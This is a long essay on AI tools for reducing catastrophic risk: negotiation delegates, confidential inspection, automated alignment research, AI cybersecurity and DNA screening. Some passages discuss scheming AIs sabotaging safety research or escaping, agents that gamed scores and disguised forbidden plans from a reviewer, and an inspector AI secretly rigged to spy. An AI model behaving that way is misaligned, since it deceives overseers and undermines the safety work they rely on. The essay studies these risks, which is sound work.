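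Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and hopes to make such cases rare or hard to recognise. In the discussion beneath *Defense favoured coordination design sketches*, supporters of the idea suggested that real people cannot calculate the best lie. They also thought it might help if the parties were negotiating over more issues, or would meet again and cared about their reputations, though they had no theorem to support this. The first argument looks weak if both sides have capable AI delegates, which could be much better than people at finding the best lie.

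### Evidence that the mediator can forget

An AI mediator could do more by checking what people tell it. If it can see in the seller's accounts that the machine cost 60 to make, it does not have to rely on the seller's word, so one of the theorem's conditions no longer holds.

People are usually reluctant to let others inspect their accounts. Companies that share secrets during a negotiation risk having the other side use them if the deal falls through. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes this as one of several "verification dilemmas". A human mediator who promises to keep quiet will still remember the evidence, but an AI mediator could be reset to the state it was in before it saw it.

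Moorhouse gave the example of someone selling a news story to a journalist. The journalist won't pay before hearing the story, but has no need to pay after hearing it. Vaintrob suggested that an AI they both trust could hear the story, tell the journalist what it is worth, and then provably forget it.

This works best for facts that leave records, such as costs, stocks or troop numbers. A party's limit often depends on how badly it wants something or how long it would fight for it, and no document reliably shows that. The parties may also hide evidence that hurts them. The mediator can partly correct for this by taking refusals into account. A seller with high costs would want to prove them, so a refusal to show the accounts suggests that the costs are low.

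### What happens when AI agents bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent with a $100 budget then bargained for that employee without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, but the employees generally considered the deals fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

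Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less; the median price was $12. It sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model got $38 from the same buyer. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A government with a weaker AI delegate might likewise sign a worse treaty without noticing, and one that understood this risk might refuse to use a delegate at all.

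The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a harder test, with 9,840 negotiations between AI models over supply contracts. The buyer knew the demand for the product and the seller did not. The models agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, before accounting for losses from delay. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires both sides to have private information. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. If delay reduces the value of a deal, that wasted 21–34% of the possible gain, though the loss may be small for agents that can finish a round in seconds.

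The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the best never did. The split of the gains also depended on which company made the model. When both sides used models from the same company, buyers received 70% of the gains with Alibaba's, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's, so giving both sides the same model does not guarantee a fair result. A reader of Forethought's designs also worried that mediators built on one model would share its biases and blind spots.

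Instructions affected outcomes much more in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations than in Anthropic's Project Deal. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. In the supply negotiations, the level of patience that researchers assigned to the agents explained 90% of the variation the experiment produced in who gained most. The results may differ because both sides in the supply negotiations knew how patient the other was, so patience gave an agent real bargaining power, whereas telling an agent to be aggressive changed only its style.

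Vaintrob's procedure leaves the final decision to humans. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how human control affects the result. In the study, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Depending on the game, players could use an AI adviser that suggested offers, a coach that commented on their own offers, or a delegate that acted for them. All three ran on the same model. Players preferred the adviser (44%) to the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gain. With the adviser and the coach, people changed or ignored the AI's suggestions and made less valuable offers. Delegates also helped players who were not using AI, whose gains rose by 21.6% because they received better offers.

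Approving a finished package should do less damage than editing every offer, which favours Vaintrob's procedure. But a parliament that amends a treaty clause by clause could lose much of what the delegates had gained. Its amendments might still be right, because every chip in the game had an exact value, while a real delegate has to find out what its user wants and may get it wrong.

The evidence on whether AI can learn people's preferences is encouraging but narrow. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared AI with human mediators in preparing people for a mediation, using only one scenario. People reported more trust and confidence after preparing with either, and the AI's error in estimating their preferences was 36% lower than the human mediators'.

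A delegate must also keep its user's negotiating limit secret. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests this with simulated opponents that change their concessions by fixed rules when an agent reveals the limit. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each leak worsens the user's deal.

### An inspector that reveals one fact

Once the parties have a deal, they need to know whether everyone is keeping it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak. In Forethought's version, called confidential monitoring and verification, an organisation that wants to prove something and the one that wants the proof jointly hire an AI auditor:

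1. They agree on the questions the auditor will answer.
2. The auditor examines all of the first organisation's relevant data and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
3. It gives both sides a report with its answers. The report also rates how good its access to the data was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it.
4. The operator deletes the data from the auditor's servers.

Cryptography can already do part of this. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but someone first has to express the statement in exact mathematical terms. An AI could answer vaguer questions, such as whether a laboratory's notes describe work on a weapon, though people would have to trust its judgement.

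Clio, an existing system that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt pointed to, uses AI to study private data without people reading it. Anthropic introduced it in December 2024 to learn how people use Claude. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts see these descriptions instead of the conversations, and the system drops groups too small to keep the people in them anonymous. Anthropic analysed a million conversations this way and also used Clio to find coordinated abuse.

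Clio is a limited model for an inspector. Users have to trust Anthropic, which already holds their conversations, but rival states would not trust each other to run such a system. Clio also leaves out small groups to protect individuals, and an inspector that did the same could miss the one person who is building a weapon.

Forethought also wants citizens to be able to check their own institutions. Agencies would deposit internal records in a secure system, where an AI would compare them with the agencies' public statements and flag contradictions without revealing the records. Forethought gives the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Developers could test the idea on documents that are now public from old cases, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. But an agency with something to hide might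 falsify its records, and a false alarm could ruin an honest agency's reputation.

### Two states and their data centres

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train AI models above a certain size. Each wants to check the other's data centres, but neither will reveal its best models or its customers' data. Vaintrob imagined that the inspecting state would build an AI it trusted, and the inspected state would show this AI what its computers were doing. The AI would report only whether the computers were being used to train a model above the limit, and the inspected state would then check that the AI had kept no other information.

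OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* lists five guarantees that such arrangements need. In this case they would mean roughly the following:

| Guarantee | What both states must be able to rely on |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The inspecting state never sees the models or customer data. |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out secrets from the inspector's report. |
| Input verification | The records are genuine and cover all the chips. |
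| Output verification | The inspector ran the agreed analysis, and nobody tampered with it. |
| Flow governance | Neither state can change the questions or the rules alone. |

The most detailed design is *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which works roughly like this:

1. Devices attached to the data centre's network record evidence of the work its chips do.
2. The host state commits itself to these records in advance, so it cannot change them later without being caught. One way is to hand over a digital fingerprint of each record, which does not reveal what the record contains.
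3. The inspectors pick some of the records at random.
4. Several different kinds of secure computer repeat the selected work and check that it matches what the host declared. They could find, for example, that chips declared to be answering users' questions were really training a new model.

The states therefore do not need to agree on one chip that both trust. Checking a random sample of records also takes less work than checking them all. If 1% of the records conceal forbidden work, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

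Sampling cannot find work that was never recorded, so the design also includes physical monitoring and an estimate of how much computing the chips could have done. Inspectors can then ask about any gap between that estimate and the recorded work. A secret data centre would escape these checks, and finding one might depend on intelligence agencies or whistleblowers.

An AI inspector could be used to spy on the host it inspects. In a comment on *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a reader imagines an AI whose makers have secretly instructed it to accuse the host falsely if it finds a certain training technique. The accusation would fail on appeal, but the makers would have learned that the host uses the technique. A yes-or-no report can leak only one bit of information at a time, which may be acceptable. The reader also suggests using five models from companies in five countries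 and releasing only what a majority of them report, so that at least three would have to collude.

The states would also have to agree on what the inspector should do and what happens when it makes a mistake. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* points out that the same questions come up when METR audits a friendly AI company. Such audits could therefore give people practice at answering these questions before rival governments have to.

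*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that workable approaches to verification exist and that investing in them now could make more agreements politically possible later. But the evidence is much thinner than for AI negotiation. As of 2025, engineers had not built or stress-tested many of the technologies, and a design that seems sound in theory may fail against a state determined to cheat.

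### After a breach

Detecting a broken promise helps only if someone can act on it. The cost of enforcing a contract can prevent a deal. Suppose a contract would bring a small firm $1,500 but has a 10% chance of leading to a dispute that costs the firm $20,000 to resolve. The expected cost of disputes is $2,000, so the firm should refuse. If an AI could settle the dispute for $100, the expected cost would fall to $10.

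Forethought uses the term "arbitrarily easy arbitration" for having an AI settle contract disputes. Before signing, both parties confirm that the AI has understood the contract. If they later disagree, it collects documents, interviews both sides, considers how different people would see the case, and explains its decision. Money the parties have set aside can then change hands automatically. The loser can pay a small fee for a review, or a larger one to involve humans. Current systems have difficulty with conflicting evidence about physical events, and courts might not recognise their decisions. Forethought suggests running an AI alongside human arbitrators on real cases and comparing the results.

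Another design, "charter tech", would look for loopholes and perverse incentives in a treaty or constitution before anyone adopted it. The same tool could also help people exploit the loopholes, so Forethought thinks it should be widely available.

Enforcement is harder between states because no court can compel them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that very reliable AI might enforce some parts of a treaty, but warned that such commitments could be dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems, more than secrets, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. Other states would need some way to hold the winner to its promises, as with the bargain between the United States and China.

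Inspection can help with this problem if it gives enough warning. If a forbidden training run takes six months to produce a decisive advantage and inspectors detect it after one, the other state has five months to respond, which makes cheating less attractive. If the advantage arrives within weeks, even an accurate report may come too late for the other state to respond.

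## What are risk-targeted tools, and does the three-way sorting hold?

Risk-targeted tools help people reduce a danger directly, for example by aligning a model, fixing software or containing an outbreak. This work is still needed even when a forecast is correct and an agreement has been signed. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt gave three examples of such tools: automated AI safety research, AI for information security, and AI that screens for dangerous pathogens or monitors their spread.

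### Alignment as a matter of compute

Few people do alignment research, and it takes years to train more. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that automation could turn alignment from something "functionally impossible" to finish in time into a matter of "devoting enough compute to it". A company cannot hire ten thousand good researchers in a month, but it could run ten thousand copies of an AI that could do their work. The amount of safety research would then depend mainly on how many chips the company gave it. Safety research has to be automated before automated capabilities research has pulled too far ahead.

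*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by Carlsmith, describes a milestone on this path called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build the MVP and then use it to finish the job faster. They might be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence without help.

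More compute only helps if somebody can tell good research from bad. Otherwise it just produces more papers. Carlsmith therefore divides research by how people check it:

- In "number-go-up" research, the aim is to raise a measurable score. Much capabilities research is like this.
- In "normal science", people check results with experiments or mathematics. Much alignment research is like this too.
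- In conceptual research, people can do little except think about whether an argument is right, as in philosophy, where they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Some alignment research falls here.

He would first automate the alignment research that people can check by experiment, then use it to develop and test ways of evaluating the rest.

### Convincing and wrong

Automated research could mislead its users even if the AI is trying to help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. If an assessment misses scheming, the developer deploys a misaligned AI while confident that it is safe, and that AI then joins the research on its successor.

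An assessment can be wrong even if every result in it is correct. Suppose a developer runs three tests, each of which would miss a hidden goal 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all fail, the chance of missing the goal rises to about 5%. Copies of one model share training data and blind spots, so Bowkis and colleagues expect their results to be more correlated than those of human researchers.

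They also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some mistakes are also unlike any a person would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

Human scientists make systematic errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, and gave it up only after experiments and a better theory. But the decisive experiment in alignment is to deploy a powerful AI and see whether it behaves, and a bad result could be catastrophic. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways around this. Developers could train AI on research that people can check and hope that its good habits carry over to research they can't, or they could use AI to help people check harder work. Neither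 approach is ready, and existing methods for helping people check harder work lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about honest mistakes. Companies face similar problems when they automate other kinds of research, so they have commercial reasons to solve them. Until they do, capabilities research will slow down as well. He concedes that some alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate.

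That reassurance is much weaker if AIs deliberately sabotage the work, because a scheming AI could do excellent capabilities research while spoiling safety research or withholding its best safety ideas. It might also use its position to escape or manipulate people. The AIs that people want to use may turn out not to scheme, or developers may learn to detect and prevent scheming. Carlsmith also considers getting useful research out of AIs that are still scheming, but finds this "quite scary".

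Even a trustworthy automated researcher needs chips, data, staff and time. Carlsmith says he has no clever answer to a shortage of these, and that restraint in building more capable AI therefore remains extremely important. If alignment comes to depend mainly on compute, a company still has to divert that compute from its products and from competing with its rivals.

### Ten failures and 1,601 attempts

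Recent evidence for the compute claim is strong where success is easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of correcting ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests in disguise. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. For each kind of behaviour, the system worked as follows:

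1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and wrote the code. A monitor rejected code that broke the rules, for instance by training on the test questions.
3. Each agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests.
4. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

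The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes methods that do poorly on one test. If a method achieves 64% of the possible improvement on one test and 1% on another, the ordinary average is 32.5%, but the geometric mean is √(0.64 × 0.01), or 8%.

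For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also collected ideas for seven of the behaviours from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

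The comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because the agents learned from their failures, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The AI's result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The agents were still far from eliminating every problem; in follow-up runs on flattery, the full system achieved only 23–29% of the possible improvement.

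In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a simulated audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This resembles the plan of using one generation of AI to align the next, though Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit used to measure the result.

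A later check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported as its best came from cheating. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the result is weak evidence of what a determined saboteur could do.

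The experiment supports the compute claim for failures that already have good tests, but not for the conceptual research that worries Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also point out that some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Each attempt to fix it would then take far longer than half an hour, and alignment could fall behind capabilities even with plenty of chips.

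### Keeping models from thieves

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hoped that AI for information security would keep powerful models from spreading. An agreement to slow down is easier to reach between two companies than among twenty, and a leading company has less reason to race if rivals cannot steal its work. Good security would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself off its developer's computers.

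Carlsmith suggests that AI might eventually prove mathematically that large amounts of the world's code are secure, which would leave attackers of every kind with much less to exploit. But some proposals for restraining AI development rely on states being able to sabotage each other's projects with cyberattacks, and better defences would weaken that threat.

The largest trial of AI for security so far has been Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. Through Glasswing, it instead gave the model to about 50 partners so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program". Attackers and defenders use the same skills, so Anthropic could choose who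 got the model first but could not develop its defensive abilities before its offensive ones.

A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older model helped it find in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, and 75 had been fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

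### Was the model really ahead?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to build attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

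The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 major organisations published serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 level, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that other tools had missed. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages for defenders were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

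So the clearest advance was in the skill that attackers need most. That is a good reason to restrict the model, but it weakens the case that defenders could not have started earlier with older models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its figures.

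By November, far more flaws had been found than fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings in Anthropic's public figures, of which only 217 (about 0.6%) were marked as fixed, but most of the findings had not been checked. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives 5,276 as the number of confirmed, distinct flaws on the public list, and 217 fixes is about 4% of those. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later tally of 629 fixes for 5,087 flaws, or 12%.

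These counts cover only open-source projects, not the flaws companies fixed in their own software. Anthropic says businesses using a publicly available Claude model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. Open-source volunteers have to read each report, decide whether it is right and design a repair. Of 34 Anthropic reports that curl's maintainer reviewed, 19 described no vulnerability, Poireault writes. An AI that wrote and tested reliable repairs might now help more than one that found another ten thousand flaws.

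The defenders' head start was also short, and it protected only the software that people repaired before it ended. In June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards against misuse. Later that month, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believed such abilities could be kept from malicious users.

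It is hard to say how much harm this has done. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The restrictions may have worked, or the flaws may not have been very useful to attackers.

Glasswing mostly protects software in general, while the 2025 proposal focused mainly on preventing the theft of AI models. Anthropic's work on its own systems is closer to that aim. EconoTimes reports that the company fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. The number of fixes doesn't show whether a capable state could still steal a model, because a single remaining weakness could be enough.

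### Screening orders and watching for outbreaks

Tools against pandemics could work through screening, which would stop someone from obtaining the material for a dangerous virus, or through surveillance, which would detect a spreading virus early enough to contain it.

Companies that make DNA to order already use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported that screening tools missed many of the more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins that the team had designed with AI, only on computers. After the tools' makers updated them, they caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team found this gap before any known attacker used it, but the remaining 3% matter because someone who can generate thousands of designs can keep trying. Screening also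 can't stop orders from suppliers that don't use it.

False alarms are a problem too. Suppose ten out of a million orders are dangerous, and a tool catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would then have to check about 10,000 false alarms to find the real threats. AI could do some of that work by checking who the customer is and whether the order fits their research.

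If infections double every four days, surveillance that detects an outbreak two weeks earlier catches it when it is about eleven times smaller. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also imagined contact-tracing apps that give each person individual advice. Moorhouse, in his conversation with Vaintrob, pointed out that a few crowded events caused much of the spread of COVID-19, so an app that told people which events to avoid might have let them otherwise live normally. Vaintrob used the app to illustrate what abundant AI labour might allow, and was not especially excited about it as a way to fight pandemics.

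### What the sorting is for

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's three kinds of tool follow the steps of dealing with a danger: identifying the problem and possible strategies, coordinating on a strategy, and carrying it out. They wrote that this division was not definitive and encouraged readers to look for others, but they guessed that the most important applications would fall inside it. They expected less from indirect help, such as better crops that might reduce the risk of war by preventing hunger.

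Risk-targeted tools fit the three-way scheme least well. Vaintrob called the category "sort of a cop-out cluster", because it includes anything that would help people already working on an important risk. Epistemic and coordination tools are defined by what they do, but risk-targeted tools are defined by the danger they address, so a system that forecasts pandemics is both epistemic and risk-targeted. A grid of functions against dangers would describe the tools more accurately than a list.

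The same monitoring software could count as either a coordination tool or a risk-targeted one. Vaintrob's coordination category includes structured transparency, such as systems that stop people from releasing viruses but don't watch everything they do. The published paper, however, lists pathogen monitoring as risk-targeted.

Tests of what AI models can do are harder still to classify. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Such a test is an epistemic tool because it produces knowledge about AI, but it is also risk-targeted because it concerns one particular danger. If companies agreed to hold back any model that scored above a certain level, the test would also become a coordination tool, because it could be used to check that they kept the agreement.

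Overlap between the three categories does no harm if the aim is to help people think of projects. It matters more when somebody uses the categories to divide money or staff, because a project that fits two of them can end up with two sponsors or none.

John Wentworth, a researcher commenting on Carlsmith's essay about AI for AI safety, proposed a stricter test, that a good division should reflect some pattern in the world. Separating two factors would make sense, for instance, if most actions affected only one of them. He thought Carlsmith's categories mostly reflected how people talk about the subject. Carlsmith admitted that his essay might be too anchored in the existing discussion, but doubted that arguing about categories in the abstract was very useful.

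The boundary between epistemic and coordination tools looks weak by Wentworth's test, since a trusted forecast can bring rivals to an agreement. The boundary between general and risk-targeted tools is firmer. A better forecasting system might help with a danger nobody has thought of yet, while a DNA screening tool will not help with stolen AI models. Suppose a general tool reduces every risk by 2% and a specialised one reduces a single risk by 10%. If there are five equal risks, both tools reduce the total risk by 2%. If the specialised tool's target makes up half of the total, that tool reduces the total by 5%. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how sure people are about which risks are largest.

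### Other ways to divide the field

Other writers group these tools differently. Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, includes epistemic and coordination tools but leaves out risk-targeted ones because they do not improve decisions in general. 80,000 Hours covers those in its separate advice on power-seeking AI and pandemics. Forethought's own 2026 series also concentrates on reasoning and coordination.

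| Division | Its parts | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt | Epistemic, coordination, risk-targeted | The steps from noticing a danger to acting on it | Tools that serve several steps |
| Carlsmith | Safety progress, risk evaluation, capability restraint | How each tool helps to keep AI under control | Dangers that do not involve misaligned AI |
| Qureshi | Epistemic, coordination | Tools that help with almost any danger | The work that follows a good decision |
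| Forethought's 2026 series | Collective epistemics, personal decision tools, strategic awareness, coordination and privacy | Who might use a tool, and how | Which danger the tool reduces |

Carlsmith's division also puts some similar-looking tools in different categories. Monitoring for rogue AI counts as safety progress because it makes capable AI safer, whereas monitoring chips to enforce a slowdown counts as capability restraint. The distinction is useful to someone designing a safety plan, but less so to an engineer who could build both tools from much the same components.

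The divisions also reflect different priorities. Carlsmith has his own leftover category, "backdrop capacity", which includes the general quality of a society's institutions, reasoning and wisdom. He doubts that safety efforts should focus on it, because its effect on the risk of losing control of AI is diffuse. The 2026 series, by contrast, is largely about improving these things. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is by far the greatest danger has reason to follow Carlsmith and put automated safety research first. The case for the general tools is stronger for someone who worries about many dangers or expects unforeseen ones.

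## How can a chosen tool be brought forward?

AI models can often do a useful job months before anyone can use them for it. Vaintrob thought that much of this delay was unnecessary. Developers first have to turn a general model into a system that does one task well, and then turn that system into a product. After that, people have to start using it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested four kinds of lever for shortening these steps:

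- collecting data about the task, and finding ways to grade how well an AI does it
- building scaffolding around the model, or training it further for the task
- persuading whoever controls computing power to spend more of it on the task
- dealing with obstacles outside AI, such as awkward interfaces, distrust, privacy worries and procurement rules

"AI Tools for Existential Security" leaves out learning algorithms, the methods by which a model learns from data, because an improvement there usually helps with everything. If models could learn from half as much data, a treaty checker and a hacking tool would both arrive sooner, probably in the same order as before. Most architectures, the basic designs of the models, are also too general to speed up one tool in particular. One exception is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed and trained to predict the shapes of proteins.

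### Records that people throw away

Published work shows people's conclusions but rarely how they reached them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggested that anyone who wants to automate a field of research should save its working notes and conversations as well as its papers. For a tool that warns people about serious mistakes, they suggested collecting known mistakes. In his conversation with Vaintrob, Moorhouse added that experienced practitioners know a great deal they have never written down, so developers might have to interview them or ask for their old emails.

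Developers of forecasting tools need data with reliable dates. If a model was trained on text from 2025, its training data includes the results of the 2024 elections, so asking it to "forecast" them only tests its memory. With dated records, developers can hide everything that came after the day of the question. Famous events are still a problem because so many other texts contain traces of them. Vaintrob suggested using obscure events, such as developments in a small town that nobody else tracks.

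MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined training a model on history in chronological order. It would train on everything up to 2015, make predictions about 2016, train on what actually happened that year, and so on. They conceded that this might be difficult and ineffective.

### Grades that teach the right skill

A good way to grade a task speeds up progress because it lets an AI practise without a human teacher. DeepMind's AlphaGo became very strong at the board game Go partly by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who has won. Public scores also give developers something to compete over.

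But training an AI to score well on a benchmark can improve its other skills too. An AI trained to persuade people of true claims, for example, will probably also get better at persuading them of false ones. A safer benchmark might test whether people answer factual questions more accurately after using the AI, which is close to one that Vaintrob proposed. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt preferred benchmarks with little of this spillover, but they did not require that there be none. If a benchmark brings a protective skill forward by three months and a dangerous one by one month, defenders still gain two months.

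Grading is much harder when nobody agrees on the right answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to grade AI's influence on political opinions without deciding which opinions are correct. It compares that influence with the effect of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again. If talking to an AI changes people's minds in a similar way, its influence is less likely to be manipulative.

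The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six leading models. Most discussed policy proposals from a set of 65 that four earlier polls had covered, while a control group talked about travel. Across the proposals, discussing policy with the AI tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, but talking about travel did not. However, similar shifts in average opinion can hide an important difference. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the AI conversations left it essentially unchanged.

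Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against training models to do well on this measure, since an AI could produce the same shifts in opinion by quite different means. The measure is therefore more useful for monitoring than for speeding up progress. Developers would also find it hard to compete on, because the six models did not differ significantly overall in their effect on opinions.

### Around the model

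Scaffolding and further training can make an existing model much better at a chosen task. Vaintrob recalled a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI that such improvements could raise performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in the original training. The next general model may make this work obsolete, but the tool will be better until then.

As with alignment research, progress on a tool will depend more on computing power as AI does more of the work, and a company will be able to change its priorities just by moving chips between projects. Computing power also matters after the research is finished, since many models give better answers when they have longer to work on a problem. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wanted company leaders and governments to agree in advance to use some computing power for protective tools.

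Moorhouse guessed that AI companies have many projects close to the cut-off for funding, so a good argument might get one of them approved. Vaintrob said she did not know how companies make these decisions.

### Finding the bottleneck

None of these levers helps much unless it acts on whatever is holding the tool back. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt advised choosing between them by looking for the likeliest bottleneck, and by considering when people will need the tool and which levers are available. A small trial with an existing model can often reveal the bottleneck:

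| Result of the trial | Likely bottleneck | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts cannot agree whether the AI's work is good | Grading | Develop a test with an agreed marking scheme |
| The work is poor, however carefully experts instruct the AI | Data | Collect examples and train on them |
| The work is good only when an expert guides each step | Scaffolding | Turn the expert's steps into software |
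| The work keeps improving as the AI runs for longer | Computing power | Secure a larger budget |
| The work is good, but the intended users cannot or will not use it | Barriers outside AI | Fix the interface, the rules or the lack of trust |

The time saved by speeding up a step also depends on which steps can happen at the same time. Suppose a tool takes six months to build and a ministry takes 18 months to approve it. If the ministry can start its review when building starts, the tool is ready and approved after 18 months, and building it twice as fast saves no time. Starting the review three months earlier saves three months. If the ministry will only review finished software, the total is 24 months, and a month saved on either step brings the tool forward by a month.

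Indirect approaches sometimes work best. If a tool lacks good data, a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting data by hand. If investors aren't interested, a rough prototype might persuade them. Vaintrob also mentioned advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to pay for a product that does not exist yet. For example, a funder might promise a sum to anyone who gets a large number of people to use a fact-checker.

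### An assistant for diplomats

A small delegation could use AI to prepare for climate talks among ten parties. Negotiators from nine African countries did something similar in Bonn in July 2025, using AI to organise their priorities and find common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). Mediation teams need such help too. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation* describes them as often small, pressed for time and short of secure analytical support.

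**Data.** The text of a treaty is public, but it doesn't show which offers failed. Developers would want successive drafts, each delegation's instructions, notes of private meetings, and later accounts of what each side would have accepted. Foreign ministries keep most of this secret, so the first data might have to come from declassified archives, interviews with retired diplomats, and practice negotiations. Practice negotiations are useful because the organisers assign each player's priorities and so know exactly what they are.

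**Grading.** In a practice negotiation, two delegations might divide 100 points among three issues according to how much they care about each:

| Issue | Delegation A | Delegation B |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | 60 | 20 |
| Timetable | 30 | 30 |
| Inspections | 10 | 50 |

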